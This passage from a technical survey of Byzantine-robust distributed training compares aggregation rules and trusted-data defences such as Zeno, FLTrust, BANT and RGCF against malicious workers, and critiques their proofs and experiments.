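Mixing did not help against every attack. Under "A Little Is Enough", the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing. The trimmed mean has the best guarantee of the four but still fell to 27% on its own. Allouah and colleagues suggested that average-case analysis might explain the benefit of mixing better than worst-case theory does. The ByzFL library that González and colleagues maintain includes both methods and two that shorten long gradients before aggregation.

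### Selecting and estimating

Some robust aggregation rules select among the workers' gradients, although robust aggregation is usually described as estimating the honest mean without trying to identify anyone. Krum returns one worker's gradient and discards the rest. Multi-Krum with m = n − b ranks the workers by score, accepts n − b of them and averages their gradients. It is effectively a gradient filter, and it can accept a malicious gradient and reject an honest one in the same step.

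Bareilles and colleagues used such a case to prove their lower bound for Multi-Krum. Suppose that of ten workers, six honest ones send 0, two honest ones with unusual data send −1, and two attackers send 0.99. The attackers' values are slightly closer to the majority's than −1 is, so Multi-Krum accepts the attackers and rejects the two unusual workers. The server then obtains about +0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25, so it steps in the wrong direction.

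The trimmed mean rejects individual entries, so it may exclude a worker for one parameter and include it for the next. The geometric median and centred clipping keep every gradient but give more distant ones less weight. This falling weight cancels the advantage that a larger vector would have under a fixed small weight.

Unlike most filters, Multi-Krum rejects a number of gradients fixed in advance. With m = n − b, it discards b gradients in every round, even when every worker is honest. A filter with a threshold can accept every gradient when none looks suspicious, but it needs a criterion for what counts as suspicious.

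## Why does comparing workers fail once half are malicious, and how does trusted data help?

When half the workers are malicious, the server can receive exactly the same gradients in two situations that call for opposite updates. Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter, and five send gradients near +1 while the other five send gradients near −1. The correct gradient is about +1 if the first five are honest and about −1 if the other five are. A rule that uses only these ten gradients must return the same value v in both situations. The distances from v to +1 and to −1 add up to at least 2, so the error is at least 1 in one of the two situations.

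Moving the two groups to +100 and −100 raises the unavoidable error to 100, while the gradients within each group stay as close together as before, so no finite κ can cover this case. Choosing between the groups at random does not help, because the expected distances still add up to at least 2.

The server cannot identify the malicious half by watching the workers for longer, because malicious workers can invent a dataset and compute gradients on it faithfully. Suppose the honest data give the loss (x − 1)²/2 and the invented data give (x + 1)²/2. For any x the server sends out, the honest group returns x − 1, which pulls the model towards 1, and the malicious group returns x + 1, which pulls it towards −1. Both groups behave consistently in every round, so the server cannot tell from their gradients which group made up its data.

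A larger malicious majority can create more than two plausible answers. If only three of twelve workers are honest, the nine malicious workers can form three more groups of three, leaving the server with four equally plausible groups.

### Short lists and verified examples

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked whether symmetries of this kind are the only real obstacle. If they are, an algorithm could still narrow the possibilities to a few. They used list-decodable learning, a framework from 2008 in which a fraction α of the data points is genuine and the rest may be anything. The algorithm returns a list of at most m answers, and at least one must lie within a distance ε of the truth.

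This is possible because bad points that resemble the genuine ones can shift an estimate only slightly, while those that would shift it a lot form a separate cluster. Charikar and colleagues gave every data point its own estimate and forced all the estimates into a small ellipse. Bad points can then affect the estimates of genuine points only by changing the ellipse's shape, and the algorithm can find and remove any that change it much as outliers.

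For estimating a mean, suppose that the genuine points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The algorithm returns a list whose length is of order 1/α, and one entry has an error of order

σ · √(log(2/α)/α).

When a quarter of the points are genuine, this bound is a constant times 2.9σ. It does not grow with the number of parameters d, but the algorithm needs at least d/α points.

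The learner still has to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner has k points verified to come from the genuine distribution. They expected on the order of log m verified points to be enough to choose among m candidates, and showed that one is enough for some problems.

The example with ten workers shows why a few trusted examples can be enough. Suppose the true gradient is +1, and the gradient on one trusted example has mean +1 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 2. The server averages the gradients of k trusted examples and picks the group of workers whose gradients have the same sign as that average. It picks the wrong group 31% of the time with one example, 2.3% of the time with 16, and less than once in a million with 100. The average of 16 examples still has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would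 make a poor update, but it is accurate enough to identify the honest group, whose average may be much more accurate.

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* gives a recent measure of what this theory can achieve. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) studied normally distributed data with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Earlier algorithms had an error of at least order √log(1/α), which is unavoidable if the length of the list is polynomial in 1/α. Chen and colleagues proved that a list of length

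L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

can contain an answer with any chosen error ε, and that no much shorter list will do. Choosing from it takes on the order of (log L)/ε² trusted points, whatever the number of parameters. For α = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, this is about 19,000 points if the constants are ignored. Averaging trusted points alone would take d/ε², or 100 million for a model with a million parameters. But the algorithm also needs a number of untrusted points that grows faster than exponentially in log L, which is far out of reach at this accuracy.

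*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), by Liu, Huang and colleagues, applies semi-verified mean estimation to distributed training, using each worker's gradient as one data point and a clean dataset on the server. The method's error does not increase with the number of parameters if the number of workers grows in proportion. A network with a million parameters would therefore need on the order of a million workers. Practical defences use trusted data more simply, to judge each gradient separately.

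### Comparing each gradient with a trusted one

The most direct test accepts a gradient if it is close to one that the server computes on its own clean data. In 2019, Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, proposed accepting worker i's gradient only if

‖gᵢ − g₀‖ ≤ ξ · ‖g₀‖

where g₀ is the server's gradient and ξ is a threshold. The server then averages the accepted gradients together with g₀, weighting each by the size of the dataset behind it. This is outright classification: a gradient that fails the test has no influence at all. If g₀ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.5, the server accepts values between 0.4 and 1.2.

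The guarantee follows from the geometry. Every accepted gradient lies within ξ‖g₀‖ of g₀, so their average does too. By the triangle inequality, the average differs from the true gradient ∇F by at most

(1 + ξ) · ‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + ξ · ‖∇F‖

regardless of how many workers are malicious. A smaller ξ limits false acceptances but causes more false rejections. The limit also tightens as the model converges and ‖g₀‖ shrinks, so more honest gradients then fail the test.

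For strongly convex losses, Cao and Lai proved that the model quickly approaches the best one, to within an error that depends on the amount of trusted data. They acknowledged that this bound is no tighter than the one for training on the trusted data alone, because it has to cover the case where every worker is malicious and the workers' gradients can only do harm. In their simulations, however, honest workers improved the result. They also described a version for servers that know an upper limit b on the number of attackers. It keeps at most the n − b accepted gradients closest to g₀ and has a tighter bound.

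FLTrust, by a different group, compares directions and ignores lengths. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, designed it for federated learning, so the server and the workers each train for a few steps and the server compares their pseudo-gradients. A worker's trust score is

sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The server rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀ and takes the average weighted by the trust scores. FLTrust therefore rejects updates that point more than 90 degrees away from the server's and weights the others. An update at 60 degrees receives half the weight of one that agrees perfectly.

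Rescaling prevents a worker from gaining influence by sending a long vector. It also lengthens short vectors, which Cao and colleagues considered more likely to come from honest workers. They left g₀ out of the average because it would always have a trust score of 1, even though it comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative dataset. In their tests, including it could make the model worse.

A trust score also increases when an update matches the noise in g₀. Suppose the true update has length 1 and each honest update, including the server's, contains independent noise of length 3. In a large model, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between an honest update and the server's is about 1/10. An attacker who knew the server's noise could send that noise as its update and score 0.95 without contributing any useful signal. An attacker who doesn't know the noise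 can't do this, so it matters that the server keeps its trusted data secret.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with fewer than 100 trusted examples. On a version of MNIST, the error rate was 4% even when 60% of the workers colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust, the same as for averaging without an attack. Their theorem also allows any number of malicious workers, but it assumes that all honest data and the trusted data come from one distribution, and its error term contains

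σ₁ · √(2/N) · √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

where N is the number of trusted examples, σ₁ measures the noise of a gradient in a single direction and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a million parameters and 100 examples, this is about 190σ₁. A bound that large cannot explain why FLTrust worked in the experiments.

The server can also use trusted data to score workers over several rounds. Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, weighted each worker's gradients by such a reputation score. A second version needs less computation, adding only an inner product to each iteration. They proved convergence for strongly convex losses with any number of attackers, but only if the attackers multiply their gradients by random noise.

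### Trying a gradient out

The server can test each gradient on its trusted data instead of comparing it with the others. It takes a trial step with the gradient and scores it by how much the loss on that data, called the trial loss, falls. Suppose the trial loss is x²/2 and the model is at x = 1, where the loss is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient of +1 moves the model to 0.9, where the loss is 0.405, so it scores +0.095. A gradient of −1 moves the model to 1.1, where the loss is 0.605, so it scores −0.105. The scores differ in size because the loss curves upwards.

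In this example, a gradient g scores 0.1g − 0.005g². The maximum score is 0.5, at g = 10, which moves the model to the minimum in one step. A gradient of 19 overshoots to −0.9, where the loss is again 0.405, so it gets the same score as a gradient of +1. The test measures only how useful a step is, so it doesn't show whether a worker computed its gradient honestly.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, the first well-known defence of this type, scored each gradient by

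f_r(x) − f_r(x − γg) − ρ‖g‖²

where f_r is the loss on a small trusted sample and the last term penalizes long gradients. With ρ = 0.0005, the value in their experiments, the score of 19 in the example falls to −0.085 while that of +1 hardly changes. The server ranks the workers by score, discards the c lowest and averages the rest. Zeno thus classifies outright, but like Multi-Krum it rejects a fixed number of gradients in every round.

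Zeno needs only one honest worker, provided that c is at least the number of malicious ones. The kth-best gradient overall always scores at least as well as the kth-best honest one. Zeno keeps n − c gradients, which is no more than the number of honest workers, so each gradient it keeps scores at least as well as an honest counterpart. It therefore keeps a malicious gradient only if that gradient is about as useful as an honest one on the trusted sample. The server draws a new sample after the gradients arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their gradients to it.

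Setting c too high is expensive. According to the theorem, the error that remains after a long run is of order

σ² · (c − b + 1)(n − b)/(n − c)²

when all honest data come from one distribution. With 12 malicious workers among 20, this is 0.125σ² for c = 12 and 2.5σ² for c = 16, twenty times as much.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and only four trusted examples per round. When 12 workers reversed their gradients and all sent the same copy, every method except Zeno diverged. Surprisingly, plain averaging performed well with eight faulty workers. They explained that neither gradient reversal nor label flipping made the gradients longer, so the honest majority could cancel out the faulty ones.

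### The flaw in Zeno's proof

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the proof of Zeno's theorem. The proof assumes that the loss on the trusted sample equals the true loss on average. This holds for a model chosen independently of the sample, but Zeno uses the sample to choose the gradients that produce the next model, so the sample makes that model look better than it is.

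The effect appears even with two equally good gradients. Suppose each would lead to a true loss of 0.5, and the trusted sample measures each loss with an independent error that is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. The server picks the gradient with the lower measured loss. That loss is 0.4 in three cases out of four and 0.6 in the fourth, so it averages 0.45, although the chosen gradient's true loss is 0.5.

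The error undermines Zeno's claim that a single trusted example per round is enough in theory because the noise in the trial loss does not affect convergence. It does not show that Zeno fails in practice. To avoid the problem, Molodtsov and colleagues kept the same trial data throughout training and included the difference between the trial loss and the true loss in their bound.

### BANT and its guarantee

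Their own method is BANT, short for "Byzantines ANTidote". It turns trial losses into weights and remembers them from round to round. Let θᵢ be the fall in trial loss that worker i's gradient would cause, or zero if the loss would rise. The server updates the worker's weight by

wᵢ ← (1 − β) · wᵢ + β · θᵢ / (θ₁ + … + θₙ)

and then uses only the gradients that lower the trial loss in the current round. Each of these counts with its weight wᵢ. BANT therefore combines an accept-or-reject test with weighting. If no gradient lowers the trial loss, the model stays where it is and the weights move towards equality.

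Suppose three workers in the example above start with equal weights and send +1, +0.5 and −1. Their scores are 0.095, 0.049 and 0. With β = 0.5, the new weights are 0.50, 0.34 and 0.17, and the server ignores the third worker's gradient despite its remaining weight. The combined gradient is 0.50 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67. Because of the memory, an honest worker with an unlucky mini-batch has no influence in that round but keeps part of its weight for the next. An attacker can keep weight in the same way, so BANT also needs the test in every round.

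The table shows how the methods treat different gradients in this example, where the trusted gradient is +1 and the threshold for Cao and Lai's method is ξ = 0.5.

| Gradient sent | Cao and Lai | FLTrust | Fall in trial loss, the basis of Zeno and BANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | accept | weight 1 | +0.095 |
| +0.1 | reject | weight 1, lengthened to +1 | +0.010 |
| +10 | reject | weight 1, shortened to +1 | +0.500 |
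| +19 | reject | weight 1, shortened to +1 | +0.095 |
| −1 | reject | weight 0 | −0.105 |

All of these tests are fixed formulas, whereas RGCF uses a neural network that learns to recognize malicious gradients.

BANT's theorem applies when the trial loss is convex and the step size γ is small enough. It bounds the expected squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, by

(4n/βG) · Δ/(γT) + 6Lγσ² + 3ζ² + 4A(N).

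- In the first term, G is the number of honest workers and Δ is the gap between the starting trial loss and its minimum. The term vanishes as T grows, but it is proportional to n/G. With one honest worker among ten, it takes ten times as many rounds to reach a given value as with ten honest workers.
- The second term comes from mini-batch noise, where L measures how quickly the gradient of the trial loss can change. Smaller steps reduce it, but more honest workers do not.
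- The third term comes from heterogeneity. The theorem requires every honest worker's gradient, apart from noise, to be within a squared distance ζ² + B²‖∇f‖² of the overall gradient, with B² at most 1/12.
- The last term measures how well N trial examples represent the distribution they came from. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as much trial data makes it about ten times smaller.

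The last two terms form an error floor that depends on both the fit and the size of the trusted data. A large sample from an unusual source removes only the last term.

Molodtsov and colleagues count the server as one of the devices, so the server itself can meet the requirement of one honest worker. If the server is the only honest device, it could train on its own data and avoid the factor n/G. As with Cao and Lai's method, the worst-case guarantee does not show that using the other workers helps.

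A variant called AutoBANT removes this factor. In each round, the server searches for the weights that give the lowest trial loss after the combined step. The theorem for AutoBANT does not require convexity, and honest workers reduce its noise term by a factor of G. However, solving the search problem only approximately adds an error.

### Experiments with malicious majorities

Molodtsov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and 500 trusted examples. The table gives the final accuracy, with the share of malicious workers in brackets. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

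| Method | No attack | Label flipping (50%) | Random gradients (50%) | Inner product manipulation (70%) | A Little Is Enough (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90% | 21% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 92% | 89% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Zeno | 91% | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| FLTrust | 77% | 69% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| BANT | 86% | 86% | 85% | 73% | 86% |
| AutoBANT | 91% | 88% | 90% | 67% | 88% |

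These results show that trusted data can keep training going when most workers are malicious, but the comparison with the older methods is less fair. Zeno discarded three of the ten gradients, although at least four workers were malicious in every attack, so the tests violated its main assumption. FLTrust reached only 77% without an attack, which suggests the set-up did not suit it. Molodtsov and colleagues attributed its failures to relying on an honest majority, but FLTrust's theorem does not require one, and Cao and colleagues reported that it worked with 60% malicious workers.

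In a medical experiment, Zeno's performance depended heavily on how many gradients it was set to discard. Five hospitals, some of them malicious, trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. When three hospitals trained on flipped labels, Zeno's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.11 if it discarded two gradients and 0.75 if it discarded three. BANT scored 0.78 without being given the number of attackers. When four hospitals attacked using inner product manipulation, BANT scored 0.68, compared with 0.83 when none attacked.

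BANT worked about equally well on CIFAR-10 with any number of trusted examples from 100 to 1,000. AutoBANT became unstable with 200 or fewer and failed to converge with 100, because it fitted the weights to noise in the trial loss. But when workers held very different mixtures of classes, BANT's accuracy swung widely from round to round, while AutoBANT's improved smoothly to more than 85%.

### Scoring compressed gradients

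Workers often compress their gradients to save bandwidth, which may leave the server unable to score them reliably. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) uses a form of compression that preserves the information needed for scoring. Each worker multiplies its gradient by a random k × d matrix S and sends the resulting k numbers. The server and the workers generate the same matrix from a shared random seed.

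Such a matrix approximately preserves inner products with high probability. For an error of ε relative to the lengths of the two vectors, k needs to be of order 1/ε², regardless of how many parameters the model has. Sending k randomly chosen entries has no such guarantee, because if a gradient is concentrated in a single entry, the sample misses that entry with probability 1 − k/d.

The server decompresses each message into a vector uᵢ and computes the score

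⟨g₀, uᵢ⟩ − (Lγ/2) · ‖uᵢ‖²

where g₀ is the trusted gradient. The inner product can be computed from the compressed vectors. Multiplied by the step size, this score is a lower bound on the fall in trial loss, so the server no longer needs to evaluate the model for every worker. In the example with x²/2, where L = 1, a gradient of +1 scores 0.95 and a gradient of −1 scores −1.05. Multiplying by 0.1 gives exactly the earlier results of +0.095 and −0.105. The rest of the method, called Grad-BANT, follows BANT.

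Shestakov and colleagues proved a guarantee that does not require convexity. Suppose the trusted gradient is always within a squared distance η₀ of the honest average. When honest workers send full gradients without compression, the bound is

(4n/βG) · Δ/(γT) + 2η₀ + 2Lγζ².

The factor n/G remains. Unlike in BANT's theorem, smaller steps reduce the effect of heterogeneity, so the error floor depends only on how well the trusted data represent the honest workers.

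Compression reduces the data sent in each round, but it also forces the server to take smaller steps. When k is much smaller than d, the largest step the theorem allows shrinks roughly in proportion to k/d. Sending a hundredth of the data per round could therefore require about a hundred times as many rounds, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that compression reduces total communication.

A full random matrix for ResNet-18 compressed to half its size would take up 37 terabytes, so Shestakov and colleagues replaced it with pairs of small matrices for each layer. These need 70 megabytes and take 6.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

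### Where trusted data come from

Ruan and colleagues excluded trust-score methods from their analysis because a clean dataset is often unavailable. In federated learning, workers may take part because the server has no data like theirs. Molodtsov and colleagues raised a similar objection to Zeno and to Cao and Lai's method. When extended to heterogeneous data, both methods require the server to hold a representative sample from all workers. Molodtsov and colleagues argued that collecting this sample would undermine the privacy federated learning is meant to provide.

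The trusted dataset can be small enough to make by hand. Cao and colleagues suggested paying people to label about 100 examples, and noted that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create data for next-word prediction. The data can also come from public sources. The hospital experiment used 100 electrocardiograms from a public collection unconnected with the five hospitals as its trial data. The objection does not apply when the server hands out the training data, as in a data centre or a volunteer computing project. Gauntlet, a filter for language-model training runs open to strangers, can also test contributions on public text.

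None of these replies solves the problem of workers with unusual but genuine data. Suppose the trusted data again give the loss x²/2. Half the honest workers have this loss too, and the other half have the loss (x − 2)²/2. The average loss of the honest workers is lowest at x = 1. There, the second group sends a gradient of −1, which scores −0.105, the same as the attacker in the earlier example. The server rejects the whole group and moves the model towards 0, where the squared gradient of the average honest loss is 1.

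In this case, a server facing few attackers might do better without trusted data. With two malicious workers among ten, the lowest possible κ is 1/3 and ζ² is 1, so the best robust aggregation rules have an error floor of order 1/3. Once half the workers are malicious, the server can no longer rely on these rules, and even poorly matched trusted data may be the only basis for choosing between the groups.

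## How does a neural network trained to reject malicious gradients work?

A server can also use trusted data in advance to train a classifier that recognizes malicious gradients. Chirra, Nadimpalli and Rao (2023) proposed such a method, the Robust Gradient Classification Framework (RGCF), in *A Robust Classification Framework for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Its filter is a small neural network that classifies each gradient separately, without comparing workers, so the server needs neither an honest majority nor an estimate of b. In the experiments, a model still learned when 90% of the workers were malicious. However, Chirra and colleagues tested RGCF only on handwritten digits and against four conspicuous attacks, and they did not prove any guarantee.

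### One worker at a time

In each step, the server picks one worker at random and sends it the current parameters x. The worker computes a gradient g on a mini-batch and returns it. The server passes g to the filter together with the loss L, which is a single number. The filter returns B = 1 if it classifies the gradient as malicious and B = 0 otherwise, and the server updates the model by

x_new = x − (1 − B) · γ · g

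A rejected gradient leaves the model unchanged, and the server picks another worker at random.

If the filter were perfect, malicious workers could only slow training. With b Byzantine workers out of n, training would take n/(n − b) times as many steps as with honest workers alone. That is 1.25 times as many when 20% of the workers are Byzantine, twice as many at 50% and ten times as many at 90%.

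The filter needs the model's approximate location in parameter space, because a gradient that is correct at one point may be wrong at another. Chirra and colleagues give it the loss as an approximation of that location. The filter therefore uses more than a gradient's direction, although their abstract describes it as using direction alone. It can also use a gradient's length, because they describe no step that rescales gradients to a common length.

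It is unclear who supplies the loss. The paper defines it as the loss on the worker's own mini-batch, which the server does not have, but in the algorithm the worker returns only a gradient. If workers report the loss themselves, a malicious worker controls both of the filter's inputs. If the server measures it on trusted data, it has to evaluate the model at every step. The pseudocode also lists two other inputs, β and r, without defining them.

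Even an accurate loss only roughly indicates the current parameters, because different parameters can have the same loss. Suppose the loss is x²/2, so the honest gradient is x. At x = −1, an honest worker sends −1 and the loss is 0.5. At x = 1, an attacker who reverses its gradient also sends −1, and the loss is again 0.5. The filter receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it must misclassify one of them. Trial losses avoid this problem because the server tests each gradient on trusted data at the current parameters.

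RGCF can work on this example if every run starts with x > 0 and approaches zero from that side. Honest gradients are then always positive, so the filter can learn to reject negative ones. The real run must therefore resemble the run used to train the filter. This convex example shows that no filter with only these two inputs can guarantee robustness to any number of Byzantine workers, although Chirra and colleagues describe their filter that way in their abstract, for both convex and non-convex problems. Their paper contains no convergence theorem.

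### Training the filter in a simulation

The server trains the filter by simulating a training run on its trusted data. It starts a model from random parameters and, at every step, simulates either an honest worker or a Byzantine one with equal probability. The filter classifies that worker's gradient, and the server adjusts the filter's weights towards the correct label, which it has because it chose the worker. The server applies every honest gradient and drops every malicious one regardless of how the filter classifies them, because an untrained filter's mistakes could otherwise derail the simulated run.

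The simulated attacker always draws each entry of its gradient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Chirra and colleagues relied on the filter to recognize attacks that were not in its training data.

The filter's own training loss is a weighted cross-entropy,

−10 · B · log B̂ − (1 − B) · log(1 − B̂)

where B is now the correct answer and B̂ is the filter's estimate of the probability that the gradient is malicious. The factor of 10 makes a missed attack ten times as costly as an equally confident mistake about an honest gradient. If the actual probability is q, the best output is not q but

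B̂ = 10q/(1 + 9q).

A well-trained filter's output reaches 0.5 when the probability q that a gradient is malicious is 1/11. If the server rejects gradients with an output above 0.5, it rejects any gradient with more than about a 9% chance of being malicious. These probabilities apply to the simulation, where half the gradients are malicious and all the malicious ones are random noise.

The filter learns from each gradient as it arrives, because storing all the gradients from a run would take a lot of memory. This ruled out support vector machines with kernels, which are classifiers with curved boundaries that cannot be trained this way. Chirra and colleagues tried logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both compare one weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, but neither classified the gradients accurately.

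They did not analyse why the linear models failed, but the simulated attack suggests a reason. Suppose honest gradients have length 1 and a linear classifier's weights are scaled to form a vector of length 1. The weighted sum is then at most 1 for an honest gradient, while for the attacker's random vector it is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any threshold that lets honest gradients through also lets through at least 16% of the random vectors.

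A neural network with a hidden layer does not have this limitation. Two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a weighted sum, which is large for a long vector in either direction. Adding several such values gives a rough measure of length. In a model with 100,000 parameters, the attacker's vector is about √100,000 ≈ 316 long, so a filter that measures length could easily separate it from an honest gradient of length 1.

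The filter in the experiments had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. It was trained on a single simulated run of 500 steps on 10,000 MNIST images, which provided about 250 honest and 250 malicious gradients. For a model with 100,000 parameters, the filter's first layer alone would have 6.4 million weights. Such a large network could learn from so few examples only if honest and malicious gradients were easy to tell apart.

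### Results with up to 100% malicious workers

Chirra and colleagues then trained an image classifier from scratch on the other 50,000 MNIST training images. The classifier had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers. All workers drew their data from the same distribution. Chirra and colleagues mention five attacks but describe only four. The random attack is another name for random noise, and the inverse attack is another name for sign flipping. In the all-ones attack, the worker sends a gradient whose entries are all 1. In the gradient shift attack, the worker adds Gaussian noise multiplied by 50 to its gradient.

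The table shows the largest share of Byzantine workers at which the model still converged. Chirra and colleagues tested each method at shares of 20%, 33%, 50% and 90%, except Bulyan, which they tested only at 20% because it tolerates less than a quarter.

| Attack | RGCF | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Inverse | 90% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 20% |
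| All ones | 90% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Gradient shift | 90% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 20% |

When half the workers were attackers, Krum's results depended on whether the attackers' gradients resembled one another. Independent noise vectors lie far apart, so Krum still chose an honest gradient. All-ones vectors are identical, so with ten attackers among 20 workers, each attacker's gradient has nine exact copies. Krum scores each gradient by adding up the distances to its eight nearest gradients, so the attackers' gradients get zero, the best possible score.

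The other rules' failures at 50% and 90% are what theory predicts for methods without trusted data. A fairer comparison would have given the same 10,000 images to other methods that can use them. Chirra and colleagues discussed two such methods, Cao and Lai's filter and Zeno, but tested neither. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* reports that Zeno did much better than a distance-based filter in a test on MNIST with 350 malicious workers among 500 and only 50 trusted images. Chirra and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a model trained on the 10,000 trusted images alone, so it is hard to judge how much the workers added.

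When 90% of workers sent reversed gradients, RGCF's loss and accuracy stayed close to those of a perfect filter, so its filter must have let through very few harmful gradients. The paper does not report how often the filter accepted malicious gradients or rejected honest ones.

When every worker was malicious, the filter rejected every reversed gradient, so the model did not change. A filter that rejected all gradients would have done equally well in this test, because without honest workers a filter can only halt learning. The server could still have trained the model on its own images.

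### Length or direction?

A filter that had learned only to reject long gradients might have produced most of these results. An all-ones vector has length √d, the same as a typical vector from the simulated attacker, and the noise added in the gradient shift attack is about 50 times that length. The random attack is a scaled version of the one used to train the filter. Only the inverse attack clearly requires the filter to judge direction, but the attacker also scales the gradient by a factor that the paper does not give. If that factor was large, the filter could have rejected these gradients by length too. Testing a simple limit on length alongside the filter would have shown whether length alone was enough.

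The filter would also have difficulty learning directions that carry over from one run to another. A neural network starts from random parameters, so a hidden unit that comes to detect vertical strokes in one run may detect curves in the next. The same entry of the gradient then plays a different role in each run. The filter was trained on a single run, so much of what it learned about direction would not apply to a test that began from different random parameters. Chirra and colleagues did not examine which features the filter relied on.

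A test with malicious gradients of normal length would have been more informative. "A Little Is Enough", which describes an attack that stays within the spread of honest gradients, had been public for almost four years. Baruch and colleagues had found that when 20% of workers were malicious, they could halve a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy.

A malicious worker could attack RGCF by estimating the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each gradient entry from its own data and sending μ + σ. The filter examines one gradient at a time, so it cannot detect that different attackers are sending the same error. If it accepts these gradients and 20% of workers are malicious, the average update shifts by 0.2σ in every entry. Over T steps, the shift adds up to 0.2σT, while random noise adds up to about σ√T. After 25 steps, the shift exceeds the noise.

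RGCF does not use the workers' histories. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound for rules of this kind, but their proof does not cover servers with trusted data. Their remedy, local momentum, is awkward to combine with RGCF. With ten workers, the server requests a gradient from each one only about once every ten steps, so an average of a worker's last ten gradients would span about 100 steps, during which the model keeps changing.

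More recent evaluations have included subtler attacks. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) used "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation as well as sign flipping in an MNIST experiment with 20 machines, four of them Byzantine. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) covered five datasets and eleven attacks, including an adaptive one.

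### A blind spot in the first layer

An attacker who knows the filter's weights can construct malicious gradients that are certain to get through. The first layer reduces the d entries of a gradient to 64 weighted sums, and the later layers receive only these sums. Any change to the gradient that leaves all 64 sums the same therefore has no effect on the filter's output. Suppose a model has three parameters and the filter computes only one sum, g₁ + g₂. The gradients (2, 1, 4) and (2, 1, −400) both give 3, so the filter either accepts both or rejects both.

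In general, the attacker can split an honest gradient g into two perpendicular parts, g = u + v. The part u lies in the space of the 64 directions that the first layer measures, and v is the rest. The attacker then sends

g_mal = u − v.

For the same loss, the filter gives this gradient the same output as g. The two gradients also have the same length, so a limit on length would not help. The inner product of g_mal and g is ‖u‖² − ‖v‖². If ‖u‖² is less than half of ‖g‖², this is negative, and the malicious gradient points more than 90 degrees away from the honest one.

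If the 64 directions were unrelated to the gradient, u would make up only about 0.06% of the gradient's squared length in a model with 100,000 parameters. Training probably increases this share, because the filter learns directions that help separate honest gradients from noise. The attacker can then send u − λv with a larger λ, although this makes the gradient longer.

A server can keep the filter's weights secret, which would make the attack harder. But the usual theory of robust aggregation assumes that attackers know the defence, and RGCF cannot offer any guarantee under that assumption.

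### Faster steps and noisier updates

Chirra and colleagues measured the average time per step over 100 steps with ten workers. RGCF took 0.063, the median 0.507, the trimmed mean 0.511, Krum 0.520 and Bulyan 42.6 (the paper gives no unit). The paper describes RGCF as about ten times faster than the other methods, but by these figures it was about eight times faster than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, and far faster than Bulyan.

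Most of this advantage comes from asking one worker for a gradient instead of ten. The median, trimmed mean and Krum require different amounts of computation but took almost the same time, so collecting the gradients probably accounted for most of it. Per gradient, the median took 0.051, slightly less than RGCF. The figures are consistent with one machine computing the ten gradients one after another. In a real cluster, ten workers compute at the same time, so waiting for all of them may take little longer than waiting for one. RGCF would still reduce total computation and communication per step.

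Bulyan's running time also depends heavily on the implementation. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) described an optimized version that computes the distances between gradients once and reuses them. Training with this version took 43% longer than ordinary training in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, while training with Multi-Krum took 19% longer. In Chirra and colleagues' test, Bulyan took 82 times as long as Krum.

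Each step takes less computation but is noisier, because it uses a gradient from only one worker. It therefore gives up the two advantages of distributed training that Xia, Tao and Li name, shared computation and larger batches. RGCF still compares well with Krum, which also uses a single gradient per step but computes ten to get it. RGCF compares less well with rules that average several gradients.

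The loss x²/2 shows how much the noise can matter. If each update uses a gradient with noise variance s², x keeps moving around the minimum, and its average squared distance from it settles at

γs²/(2 − γ).

With γ = 0.1, this is 0.053s² for one gradient and 0.0053s² for an average of ten. To match the average, RGCF would have to reduce its learning rate to about 0.01. It would then need about ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, which cancels the saving per step.

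Early in training, when the true gradient is much larger than the noise, one gradient is almost as useful as an average of ten, so using only one saves computation. The experiments used mini-batches of 128 easy images, which probably kept the noise low. The server could instead collect gradients from all ten workers, filter each one and average those it accepts. This would reduce the noise but require ten gradients per step, and Chirra and colleagues did not test it.

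### A filter larger than the model

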